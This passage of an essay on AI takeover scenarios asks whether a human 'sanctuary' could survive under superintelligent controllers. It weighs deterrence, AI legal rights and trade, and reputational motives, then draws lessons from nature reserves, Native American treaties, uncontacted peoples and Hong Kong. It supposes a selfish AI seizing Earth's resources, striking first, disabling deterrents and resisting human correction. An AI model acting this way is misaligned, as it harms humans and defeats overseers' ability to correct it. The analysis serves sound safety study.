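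| Industry elsewhere is 99 times as large | 0.01 | Over 1% of output | Over 10% |
| The AI uses the whole Sun | 4.5 × 10^-10 | Over 0.000000045% of output | Over 0.00000045% |

In the last row, almost any penalty is enough, and competition between generous and selfish systems would hardly matter. If the generous systems differed only in sparing Earth, the selfish ones would double their lead only after the economy had doubled about 2.2 billion times, which is impossible in a finite universe. But early on, when Earth is half of everything, even taking all the resources of every selfish system the monitors caught would not stop the uncaught ones from spreading.

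Whether a threat deters the AI also depends on who makes it. The threatened loss must match what the AI could gain from the whole of Earth. This is a tiny fraction of the solar system's output, but residents with only Earth's resources might struggle to do that much damage. A friendly controller with a thousandth of the solar system's output would have over two million times as much as Earth, and could easily threaten a large enough loss if it was willing to risk a war. The reserve's small size therefore makes it much easier for such a controller to defend the residents, though it does little to help them defend themselves.

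A small share of the available resources also doesn't necessarily reduce how much an AI has to care. If Earth would add 1,000 units to what the AI can achieve, the lower bound on α is 0.9994, even if the AI already has a billion other planets. But if all the Sun's output is worth only 1,000 units to it, Earth's share is worth 0.00000045 units, and the bound falls below one in a million. As in the earlier dispute about giving up a billionth of the universe, the answer depends on whether the AI considers the share or the absolute amount.

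### Is taking Earth worth the trouble?

Matthew Barnett thinks people underestimate a selfish AI's reasons to behave well. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that AI systems with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape from them. In discussion with Yudkowsky's defenders, Barnett also questioned whether an AI would gain more than it lost by killing people for their atoms. Atoms are plentiful elsewhere, and the victims would resist. The AI would also have to overcome the laws and norms against such killing, and other AI systems would learn that it was dangerous.

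Barnett gave the example of Costa Rica, which the United States could easily conquer. Conquering it would be irrational if the United States would lose more than it gained, even if the losses were small. Others replied that a superintelligence with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone responded, so it would lose almost nothing to resistance. Barnett doubted that its losses would be literally zero.

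Barnett is right that the two quantities must be compared, and the table suggests that even a small loss could be enough to deter the AI once it has the whole Sun. But killing people for their atoms is the least plausible motive for harming them. An AI would more likely want the land, factories and sunlight they use, which would be far more valuable just after a takeover. The United States would also anger its voters and allies if it invaded Costa Rica, whereas a controller might have no voters or allies.

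The argument about law has a similar weakness. Barnett describes a completely selfish man who obeys the law because otherwise nobody would trade with him and he might go to prison. This shows that alignment isn't always necessary for good behaviour, but the man behaves well because he needs other people and they can punish him. Residents of a sanctuary could give an AI neither reason to obey. Other controllers could, if they wanted the law to protect humans as well as themselves.

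Barnett also holds that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, humans would lose nothing if bargaining failed. But it could leave them worse off without violence by outbidding them for energy and materials. Mohseni adds that some people want the power to correct the AI as well as a comfortable life. An AI with its own goals would resist being corrected even if it was easily satisfied, and the more effective the corrections were, the more it would have to care about humans to accept them. Residents who wanted only to be left alone would be asking for less than people who also wanted that power.

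### Rights for AI, and trade that has to continue

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They consider AI that is roughly as capable as humans, and argue that without such rights, humans and AI systems each have a reason to strike first. In their illustration, a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

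Contracts add many small exchanges, and each side gains 3 from every one. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack. Contracts support peace better than a mere promise not to switch AI systems off, because both sides gain each time they keep the agreement. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis in an experiment who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace.

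Their calculation treats a gain far in the future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only if the discount is small enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is better. For continued exchange to be better, the discount must be below 0.06% per exchange. If the exchanges are a day apart, that is about 20% a year, which isn't a very demanding limit.

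A more serious difficulty is that the trade might end. Salib and Goldstein note that the peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed last round. An AI that could predict when robots would replace its last human suppliers would know roughly when the last round was coming, and might attack earlier. AI systems might also trade with humans for land and minerals, but only until they had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose will not protect people who have nothing to offer.

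They also mention building a "dead hand" system that would make an attack less rewarding by destroying resources the AI wanted if it took over. In Mohseni's terms, this would raise γ. It might deter an AI that still depended on Earth's factories, but residents would be threatening to wreck their own home, and a superintelligence would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking.

According to Forethought's discussion of the same name, the pair's later paper *Liberalism Forever* starts from the assumption that free markets and democratic government may already provide most of the answers for governing the far future. That might well be right for controllers who need one another. But by Mohseni's reasoning about laws in general, residents without leverage would still depend on the values of whoever enforced their rights.

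### Sparing the weak to look trustworthy

Controllers might protect humans to show one another that they can be trusted. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that an AI that disposes of humans as soon as they are weak shows its peers that its commitments depend on the balance of power. Other AI systems would then be less willing to share infrastructure with it or delegate work to it. They would also have a personal interest in how weaker parties are treated, because newer systems will eventually overtake today's strongest AI. Hendrycks admits that concern for reputation rarely prevents betrayal by itself.

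A superintelligence might spare humans to protect its reputation, since doing so could take very little of its resources. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument suggested that it might one day meet alien AI systems, or discover that it was in a simulation, and then be judged by how it had treated its makers. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of losing a thousandth of everything it had because of a bad record, its expected loss would be one part in a billion. That is about twice the share of the sun's light that reaches Earth, so it would lose less by leaving Earth its sunlight.

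However, chances this small are easy to invent on either side. An alien judge might despise an AI for wasting a planet on humans out of sentiment. Another reader objected that humans would count as no more than "rocks" to a superintelligence, so destroying them would not show how it treated its equals. People reason this way about animals. For example, a bank does not refuse to lend to a cattle farmer because he sends cows that depended on him to slaughter.

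If the controllers had promised one another to leave humans alone, any controller that attacked the sanctuary would be breaking its word to its equals, who would have good reason to remember it. This gives humans a reason to seek such promises between the controllers, as well as promises made to humans, while they still have some leverage. These promises would not restrain a controller that had already defeated all its rivals, or one that could attack without anyone finding out.

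## How well have nature reserves held up?

Wild animals have nothing to bargain with, yet people have set aside large areas for them. The United States founded Yellowstone, the first national park, in 1872, so we have about 150 years of evidence on how creatures fare when they depend on a stronger party's goodwill.

Measured by area, the record is very encouraging. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026), conserved areas covered 18.4% of the world's land and 10.0% of its seas in June 2026, up from 7.7% and 0.4% in 1990. About half of the present area dates from after 2010, and governments aim to reach 30% of both land and sea by 2030. Conserved areas cover 23.2% of national waters but only 1.4% of international waters, where no single government is in charge. This suggests that a sanctuary would be harder to arrange in territory that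 several controllers shared.

These figures measure what governments have declared protected, whether or not they enforce it. Mongabay's *10% of the ocean is protected now, just 20% more to go* (2026) reports that only about 3.3% of the ocean is fully or highly protected. Losses can also go unnoticed when the total is growing, because the world database deletes an area once it is no longer conserved.

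### Taking protection back

Researchers count legal reductions in a reserve's protection, but not poaching or other illegal damage, as protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD). Downgrading loosens the rules on what people may do in a reserve, downsizing shrinks its legal boundary, and degazettement ends its protection altogether.

The fullest published count of rollbacks in reserve protection comes from Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*. They searched legal archives and consulted experts on the United States and the nine Amazonian countries, then added records from 66 other countries, some from chance finds and volunteers. Governments had loosened the rules 2,705 times, shrunk reserves 698 times and abolished them 346 times, a total of 3,749 rollbacks in 3,048 reserves. These affected nearly 2 million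 km², about the size of Mexico.

| Region | Period | Rollbacks | Area losing protection (km²) | Area with looser rules (km²) | Share linked to large-scale industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1892–2017 | 269 | 15,555 | 511,307 | 13% |
| Amazonian countries | 1961–2017 | 440 | 154,857 | 209,004 | 83% |
| World | 1892–2018 | 3,749 | 519,857 | 1,659,972 | 62% of those with a known cause |

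Large-scale industry here includes mines, dams, roads, oil wells and plantations. Another 28% of the rollbacks with a known cause happened because local people needed or claimed the land. Some rollbacks were harmless or even fair. For example, 186 of the 269 US rollbacks came from a single 2016 rule that lets Native American tribes gather plants in national parks if this does no significant ecological harm. Worldwide, 89% of rollbacks came from legal acts that changed several reserves at once, so dividing a human sanctuary into many enclaves would give little security if one law governed them all.

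Governments enacted 78% of the rollbacks after 2000, no doubt partly because there were many more reserves to roll back. The count had risen to more than 4,400 by 2020, according to PADDDtracker, a public database of rollbacks, and the area affected is now nearly the size of India.

Reserves also have to survive repeated attempts to weaken their protection. Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years. Governments later reversed 24% of the world's rollbacks of protection, and 67% of those in the Amazonian countries, but reversal can't always undo the damage. In 1905 Congress cut Yosemite National Park by 30% to allow forestry and mining. Forests that lost protection then and never regained it are more fragmented today than those that kept or regained it.

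Two national monuments in Utah, Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante, have changed size with the presidency. Donald Trump cut them by 85% and 51% in 2017, and Joe Biden restored them in 2021. In 2026 Trump cut them again, by 2.93 million acres (11,900 km²), leaving barely a tenth of the land protected, according to ECOticias' *Trump cut Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante by 2.93 million acres* (2026). That is about three-quarters of the area that Golden Kroner and colleagues found the United States had removed from protection between 1892 and 2017. Trump had already opened part of a huge Pacific reserve to commercial fishing, according to Mongabay's *Trump opens massive marine protected area to commercial fishing* (2025). *Unprotecting American Lands* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for American Progress, counts more than 86 million acres (348,000 km²) of public land affected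 by Trump's moves to remove protections.

Nobody knows how long protection usually lasts. In University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation*, the researcher Dr Pienkowski calls this a major blind spot. But the Amazonian figures allow a rough estimate. About 12% of the region's state reserves had at least one rollback in 56 years. If the risk was constant, the yearly rate was

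−ln(0.88) ÷ 56 ≈ 0.0023

or 0.23%. At that rate, only one reserve in ten would get through a thousand years without a rollback. Governments abolished far fewer, about 1.6%. At the corresponding yearly rate, three-quarters would still exist after a thousand years, but only about 6% after ten thousand. Many of the reserves are less than 56 years old, so the true yearly risks are probably higher.

### Farms and roads inside the boundary

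A reserve can keep its legal status and still fill up with farms. *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure* (Jones, Venter and colleagues, 2018) compared reserve boundaries with a world map of buildings, farming, grazing, population, night lights and transport routes. It found that 6 million km² of protected land, or 32.8%, was under intense pressure. *Poorly protected areas*, an article in TheScienceBreaker by two of the same researchers, Jones and Watson, adds that only 42% of protected land was free of measurable pressure, most of it deep in the Amazon, in deserts or in the far north. At the time, 111 countries had met a target of protecting 17% of their land, but 74 of them would have missed it if land under intense pressure had not counted.

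But a reserve founded around existing villages would look like a failure on such a map even if it had kept out every new one. A fairer test compares a reserve with what would have happened to the same land without protection. Geldmann, Manica and colleagues (2019), in *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas*, estimated this for 12,315 reserves in 152 countries. They divided the land into cells of about 77 km² and matched each protected cell with an unprotected one in the same country that had the same soil type and land cover, and similar climate, terrain, accessibility and earlier human pressure. They then tracked population, night lights and cropland from 1995 to 2010.

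On average, protection did not slow the growth of human pressure on reserves. Reserves did better than comparable unprotected land in North America, Australasia, Europe and northern Asia, but worse in most of the tropics. In sub-Saharan Africa, cropland spread almost twice as fast inside reserves as on comparable land outside. Forests were an exception, with pressure on them growing less inside reserves than outside in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra.

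Reserves look better when judged by whether animals survive. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compares the ranges of 483 land mammals in the 1970s with their ranges today. On average, a species had lost a third of its range, and 86% of the loss was outside reserves. Species disappeared from areas continuously protected since the 1970s at half the rate they did from matched land that was never protected.

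The two results are compatible, because Geldmann and colleagues' index leaves out hunting, and a reserve that loses land to farmers may still keep out enough hunters to save its animals. Survival is the more important measure for a human sanctuary. Halving the rate of local extinction is an achievement, but people inside a sanctuary would want much better odds.

### Why some reserves exist only on paper

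Conservationists use the term "paper parks" for reserves that exist on record but have no real protection. One reason is a lack of money. International funding falls $4 billion a year short of what the 30% target requires, according to a report described by HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments that supports the target. Geldmann and colleagues also found that reserves did better in countries with higher human development, perhaps because those countries have less corruption and stronger law enforcement.

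But Watson, quoted by the conservation charity The Nature Conservancy, says richer countries do no better, and singles out Australia and the United States for doing badly. This disagreement probably arises because Jones and colleagues measured how much pressure there was, while Geldmann and colleagues measured how fast it grew compared with similar land. A rich country may have old roads and farms all over its reserves and still add few new ones.

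Guards ought to matter too. Geldmann and colleagues found no link between management scores and results in the 407 reserves with scores, but they blame poor data and cite other studies in which funding and enforcement helped. Jones and colleagues found that pressure rose least in large reserves with strict rules.

Remoteness helps less than it seems to, because a remote reserve can look effective when there was nothing to keep out. *Causal inference in conservation policy* describes a study of European reserves that found no significant effect on vegetation, possibly because the reserves were in places with little economic activity. In Geldmann and colleagues' sample, remote reserves did worse relative to matched land than reserves in busier areas did. Illegal activity may go unnoticed in remote reserves, or settlers may be moving there in search of farmland.

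Governments often set up reserves without consulting the people most affected, as *The obsolescence of protected area categories in a polycrisis world* points out. Geldmann and colleagues suggest that this can backfire by weakening the rights of local communities, which may have been keeping outsiders away. A few underpaid rangers then have to do that job. This is a good reason to give the residents of a human sanctuary legal authority over intruders, even if they need the protector to enforce it.

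### The oryx and the oil

Sultan Qaboos bin Said of Oman founded the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary and later shrank it. The Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, was extinct in the wild in Oman by 1972. *The re-introduction of Arabian oryx to the Al Wusta Wildlife Reserve* (2011), a case study from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, describes how the sultan's project began releasing captive-bred animals in 1982. In January 1994 he gave their range legal protection in *Royal Decree 4/94 Concerning the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary*, and UNESCO added it to the World Heritage List the same year.

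The herd grew to about 450, but guards couldn't patrol 34,000 km² of unfenced desert, and poachers took most of the animals. Oil companies were also interested in the land. In 2006 the World Heritage Committee (2006), which is in charge of the list, noted reports that the sanctuary's management plan would conditionally allow oil, gas and mineral production in every zone. It also noted that Oman had transferred an agreement for exploration inside the sanctuary from one international oil company to another. The committee asked for a final map of the revised boundaries by 1 February 2007.

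Four days before that deadline, the sultan issued *Royal Decree 11/2007 Amending the Annex Attached to Royal Decree 4/94* (2007), which replaced the annex that defined the boundary. The new annex, summarised in FAO's *Royal Decree No. 11 of 2007* (2007), reduces the sanctuary to 2,824 km², about a tenth of its former size. The sultan issued both decrees "in pursuance of public interest".

By then only 65 oryx remained, including about four breeding pairs, according to UN News' *Oman sanctuary first site to be removed from UNESCO’s World Heritage List*. At first the World Heritage Committee pleaded with Oman and voted to keep the site on the list, but then deleted it in *Arabian Oryx Sanctuary (Oman) (N 654)* (2007), the first time it had removed any site. It blamed the smaller boundary and Oman's plans to explore for oil and gas in the original area. Oman had broken its treaty obligations,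 and the committee responded by withdrawing its recognition, which did not help the oryx.

The herd later recovered. Oman fenced the smaller reserve and gave it an anti-poaching force. A captive herd started in 1998 had grown from 38 to 381 by 2011, and that year keepers released about 60 oryx inside the fence. By 2017 there were 680 oryx, and officials credited the increase to more rangers, according to Oman Observer's *680 Arabian oryx in Oman* (2017). Oman Observer's *Arabian Oryx reserve supports ecotourism* later put the number at about 900, twice the earlier peak.

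The oryx ended up safer on a tenth of the land with guards than on the whole reserve without them. Shrinking the reserve may not itself have made them safer, since Oman could have fenced the same core and kept the rest as a reserve. But the oryx can no longer leave, and IUCN warns that the fence could trap them in a drought, as happened in a similarly fenced Saudi reserve where large numbers died.

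### Would people do better than oryx?

Governments tend to put reserves on land that nobody badly wants, which makes protection look stronger than it is. Just after an AI takeover, Earth would be the most valuable place available, so the record of reserves is too optimistic a guide to those years. The record may be too pessimistic about later years, because settlers looking for farmland move towards remote reserves, whereas an expanding machine economy would mostly move away from Earth. Even so, land can become valuable again when someone finds a new use for it, as Oman's desert did.

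Humans also have the advantage of speech. Unlike animals in a reserve, residents of a sanctuary could act as their own wardens and report every intrusion. They could also plead with the protector, but this is a smaller advantage because animals already have people to plead for them. For example, Mongabay's *COP17* (2026) reports that more than 80 organisations urged governments at a UN biodiversity summit to keep mining, oil and gas out of protected areas. Those advocates are human, like the officials they lobby, and many of them can vote. Residents of a sanctuary would have no such standing with the controllers unless some controllers took up their cause. Residents could also alarm their protector by organising, a risk that animals in a reserve don't pose.

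A superintelligent economy would be far richer than today's protectors and could easily afford to watch every kilometre of a border. That would solve the shortage of guards, and nobody would need to farm inside a reserve to eat. The larger problem would remain, because governments themselves approved the mines, dams and oil wells behind most rollbacks. The United States was already one of the richest countries in the world when it shrank Yosemite, and far richer when it shrank Bears Ears. Wealth makes a sanctuary easier to afford but doesn't stop the protector from changing its mind, and the protector's rivals may be just as rich.

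Conservationists mostly try to save species and populations, not individual animals. IUCN's case study reports that the Oman project rated itself "Successful", even though the wild herd had lost about six of every seven animals before it recovered. If a human sanctuary lost the same share of its people and later rebuilt its numbers from a few hundred in a guarded compound, the species would have survived, but hardly anyone would call the sanctuary a success.

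## What has happened to peoples and territories under a stronger power's promise?

Unlike oryx, people can negotiate the terms of their protection and complain when the stronger side breaks them. Native American peoples have done both for two centuries. The record is unusually detailed because the United States signed hundreds of treaties with them, and its courts still enforce some of these.

### The Black Hills

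In 1868 the United States signed a peace treaty with the Sioux, a group of peoples on the northern plains, after a war it had not won. The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, reproduced on FindLaw, quotes a 1904 description of the treaty as the only case in which the government had gone to war and then conceded everything its enemy demanded.

The *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)*, whose text is available from the National Archives, reserved about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The United States promised to keep unauthorised outsiders from settling there or passing through, and to abandon its forts in the hunting grounds to the west. Any cession of reservation land required the signatures of three-quarters of adult Sioux men.

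Six years later an army expedition led by George Custer found gold in the hills. According to the National Park Service, the army tried to keep miners out, but each time it removed some, others took their place. General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to stop the prospectors but let it be known that he would gladly support settlement if Congress opened the land. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million, so the talks failed. That November President Ulysses Grant secretly decided that the army would stop resisting the miners because he believed resistance only made them more eager.

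The Sioux lost the Black Hills within sixteen months. Officials ordered Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by the end of January 1876, though the winter was too severe for the journey. The army then pursued those who stayed out as "hostiles". Sioux and Cheyenne fighters destroyed Custer's detachment that June, but those who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses and had to live on government rations. The treaty had guaranteed rations for only four years, and that guarantee had expired in 1872. In August 1876 Congress refused to pay for more food until the Sioux gave up the hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed the agreement, but Congress made it law in 1877 and took well over 7 million acres (28,000 km²).

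The Sioux agreed terms with the United States while they could still fight, but needed those terms most once they no longer could. Humans would be in the same position in a partition with AI. The treaty's rule that three-quarters of adult Sioux men had to approve any loss of land was a sensible safeguard, but the United States could pass a law ignoring it. And once the Sioux depended on rations, Congress could take their land by withholding food. A protector would have the same power over a sanctuary that relied on imports.

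### Selling off the reservations

Congress took far more land by less violent means. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into family plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, and offered the rest for sale as "surplus". Its supporters believed that private property would "civilise" Native Americans, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*, and many thought they were helping. Some owners later sold their plots, and swindlers took others. Native Americans had 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million by 1934, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from the US emergency agency FEMA. On average, they lost 2.2% of their remaining land each year, a rate that would halve a territory every 31 years.

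Tegmark's human-only zones ban the sale of land to non-humans, and the Dawes Act shows why residents might want such a ban. The Act also shows that a protector can abolish communal ownership while sincerely believing this benefits the owners.

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache challenged the sale of their land in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). Their 1867 treaty, like the Sioux treaty, required three-quarters of adult men to approve a sale. In 1892 government negotiators collected 456 signatures on an agreement to break up the reservation. The local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so 81% had signed. But the government's own payment roll later listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which put the share at only 71%. The tribes also complained that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, when the agreement provided about $1. Congress approved the agreement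 anyway in 1900, as a section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The president opened about two million acres to settlers in August 1901, while the tribes' appeal was still pending.

The court ruled that Congress could break treaties with Native Americans, and that judges could not question its motives. It presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" and did not consider whether the allegations of fraud were true. If the tribes had been injured, only Congress, which had broken the promise, could grant a remedy.

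### What the courts gave back

The Sioux spent most of the following century pursuing their claim. They needed a special act of Congress to sue, and obtained one in 1920. They lost in 1942, tried again before a new claims commission, and won in 1980 after Congress passed another law to let the courts reconsider. The Supreme Court decided that judges should examine the historical record instead of presuming that Congress had acted in good faith. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the hills in 1877, plus interest at 5% a year.

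With simple interest, the award came to about $105 million. If the interest had compounded, it would have been

$17.1 million × 1.05^103 ≈ $2.6 billion

The long delay therefore saved the government a great deal of money, and the government kept the land. The Sioux want the hills back, so they have refused payment, even though the fund stood at $1.3 billion in 2011 and unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation exceeded 80% (PBS, 2011). They were still refusing in April 2025 (Nauman, 2025).

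The Creek did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). In the 1830s the United States had forced them out of Georgia and Alabama and promised them a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. Congress later shrank the reservation, divided what remained into plots and abolished the tribal courts, but it never passed a law ending the reservation. The court therefore held, by five votes to four, that the reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law. Oklahoma lost the power to prosecute Native Americans for crimes on the reservation, which includes most of Tulsa, though people outside the tribe kept the land they had bought.

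The judges in the majority warned that if states could shrink reservations, tribal rights would depend on the neighbours least inclined to respect them. But they accepted that Congress could end the reservation if it said so clearly. In 2022, after one of the five judges in that majority had died, the court let states prosecute non-Natives for crimes against Native Americans on reservations, again by five votes to four. An appeals court was due to hear arguments in November 2026 about whether the Osage reservation still exists and how far Muscogee (Creek) authority extends (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). The law professor Sarah Krakoff told The Intercept (2020) that tribes have to go to court to enforce their treaty rights.

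Tribes have recovered money more easily than land. The government has paid over $3.7 billion to settle the claims of more than 100 tribes, according to Indian Gaming's *Interior Department Statement on Pembina Judgment Fund Settlement*. It also spent $1.69 billion buying out individual owners and restored nearly 3 million acres to tribal ownership, according to the Interior Department's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023). Those acres are about 3% of the land Native Americans lost between 1887 and 1934.

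### Peoples who refuse contact

The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have no treaty with anyone. Probably between 50 and 200 people live there, on about 60 km² of forest, and they usually shoot arrows at visitors. India has legally protected the island since 1956 and bans boats from going within five nautical miles (9 km) of it. Officials used to bring coconuts and other gifts, but ended these visits in the 1990s, partly because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases.

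Few people have broken the ban and landed. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. India prosecuted none of the islanders and left Chau's body where it was. A few months before Chau's death, it had dropped a separate permit requirement for foreigners visiting 29 islands, including this one, to encourage tourism. In March 2025 another American landed briefly and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the beach. He was arrested two days later.

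North Sentinel is the most successful human sanctuary in the record, and the closest to what advocates of a sanctuary after superintelligence have in mind. India leaves the residents alone even though they make nothing it wants, could not resist its navy, and have never asked for protection. But the island has no harbour and no known minerals. In 2022 India approved a huge port, airport and new town on Great Nicobar, which is in the same chain of islands and close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Great Nicobar is also the home of the Shompen, a few hundred hunter-gatherers, most of whom avoid outsiders. India's restraint on North Sentinel may therefore depend more on how little the island offers than on a commitment to protecting its people.

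Brazil has tried to do the same over a much larger area. Until 1987 its officials used gifts to attract isolated peoples, many of whom then died of disease. Since then the policy of its Indigenous agency, FUNAI, has been to locate these peoples, keep others away and leave them alone unless they seek contact. Intruders can unintentionally kill them by bringing disease. The Latin America Bureau reports that the Nambikwara almost died out after a highway through their land brought measles and influenza, and that dams, roads and railways now threaten at least 35 uncontacted groups in South America.

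Protection for the Yanomami, who live on both sides of Brazil's border with Venezuela, has depended heavily on who is in government. Most Yanomami have some contact with outsiders, though at least one group in their territory avoids it. In the late 1980s up to 40,000 gold miners invaded, several times the number of Yanomami in Brazil, and by campaigners' estimates a fifth of the Yanomami there died within seven years. The government at first proposed to recognise only 19 separate patches, about 30% of the land. After an international campaign, President Fernando Collor recognised all 96,000 km² in May 1992, days before Brazil hosted a United Nations environmental summit.

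The legal boundary has not changed since, but the miners came back. By 2022 there were about 20,000 of them, and the president, Jair Bolsonaro, wanted to legalise mining on Indigenous land. The miners brought malaria and poisoned rivers with mercury. Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, declared a health emergency in January 2023 and sent in police and troops, who destroyed aircraft and drove most of the miners out.

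In October 2025 the campaign group Survival International identified at least 196 groups living without contact, the fullest count of such peoples. Mongabay (2025) reports that 188 are in South America, 124 of them in Brazil. Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining about 40% and agribusiness around 20%, according to CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*. Survival International warns that almost half could disappear within ten years, but Daniel Aristizabal, who represents an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay he could not endorse that claim. The forecast comes from a campaign group, and nobody can count deaths among people who live without contact.

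In 2026, Brazil's FUNAI spent 60 days marking the border of the Kawahiva's 411,000-hectare (4,110 km²) territory (Mongabay, *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades*, 2026). But Peru's government blocked a proposal to protect the territory of the Mashco Piro, who number about 750 and are probably the largest uncontacted people in the world (Heath, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory*, 2026). Less than two months earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had held a hearing on whether Peru had violated the Mashco Piro's rights (Mongabay, *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon*, 2026).

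A policy of leaving people alone works only if their land can still feed them. On 16 November about 20 isolated Awá people in north-eastern Brazil walked up to a village of another Indigenous people, the Guajajara (Mongabay, *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability*, 2026). They wanted food, probably because the destruction of the forest had left them short of it (Rao, *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, 2026).

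### Hong Kong's fifty years

Hong Kong had a much stronger position than any of these peoples. It was a rich city of over six million when Britain returned it to China in 1997, with an economy about 18% as large as the mainland's. In a 1984 treaty registered with the United Nations, China had promised that Hong Kong would keep its courts, its freedoms and its capitalist economy for fifty years, with a "high degree of autonomy" in everything except defence and foreign affairs. Britain had little choice but to leave, because its lease on most of the territory was expiring.

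For some time China had good reasons to keep the promises about Hong Kong it had made in its treaty with Britain. It raised money through Hong Kong and hoped the arrangement would also appeal to Taiwan. When half a million people marched against a proposed security law in 2003, the local government withdrew it. But China's economy grew much faster than Hong Kong's, which by 2020 was only about 2% the size of the mainland's. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance.

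After huge protests in 2019, China's legislature imposed a national security law on 30 June 2020, bypassing Hong Kong's legislature. Residents could not read the text until it took effect. The law allows life imprisonment for the most serious cases of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. In 2021 China cut the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90, and required all candidates to be vetted. Britain declared China in breach of the treaty. China denies this, and says that it restored order and that Hong Kong remains autonomous.

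Twenty-three years into a fifty-year promise to Hong Kong, China removed the parts of the arrangement that let residents challenge its authority. It has kept the parts that are useful to it, including Hong Kong's separate currency, customs border and low taxes. Britain could not enforce the treaty, but it offered millions of Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship, and well over 100,000 have moved to Britain. This chance to leave helped many of them more than the original guarantee did. Residents of a sanctuary would have a similar option only if another controller was willing to take them.

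### Which states disappear

Full independence has often failed to protect weak countries too. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead once it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, 66 of the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000 died, about three-quarters of them violently. Before 1945, a state disappeared about once every three years.

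Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the most danger. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory, and neither can reliably promise not to, so both have a reason to seize it first, even if neither otherwise wants it. The classic example is Poland, which its neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up between 1772 and 1795.

Since 1945 it has become rare for a state to be eliminated by force. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored its independence within seven months. But powerful countries found they could control weak ones by replacing their governments without changing their borders. The norm is also not secure, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Fazal warned that conquest could become common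 again if the invasion succeeded.

A sanctuary would have no independent foreign policy, so by Fazal's definition it would count as a dead state from the start. Her findings still help decide where to put it. A reserve between two hostile controllers would be a buffer, and each might seize it to keep the other out, even if both were fond of humans. The decline of conquest after 1945 is more encouraging, because it suggests that powerful parties can protect weak ones by agreeing on a rule among themselves. But a superpower backed that rule, and nuclear weapons and the growth of trade probably also made conquest less attractive.

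### What the broken promises had in common

The table compares how long several promises lasted before the protector broke them or let others break them on a large scale. It includes the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking territory that the League of Nations awarded to Finland in 1921 on condition that Finland protect its language and limit land sales to outsiders.

| People or territory | Promise | Main breach | Years it held | What had changed |
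|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux | 1868 | Army stops keeping miners out, 1875 | 7 | Gold |
| Kiowa, Comanche and Apache | 1867 | Congress breaks up the reservation, 1900 | 33 | Settlers wanted farmland |
| Yanomami in Brazil | 1992 | Second gold rush, from about 2019 | 27 | A president who favoured mining |
| Hong Kong | 1997 | National security law, 2020 | 23 | Protests, and less need for the city |
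| North Sentinel Island | 1956 | None by India | 70 so far | Very little |
| Åland Islands | 1921 | None | 105 so far | Very little |

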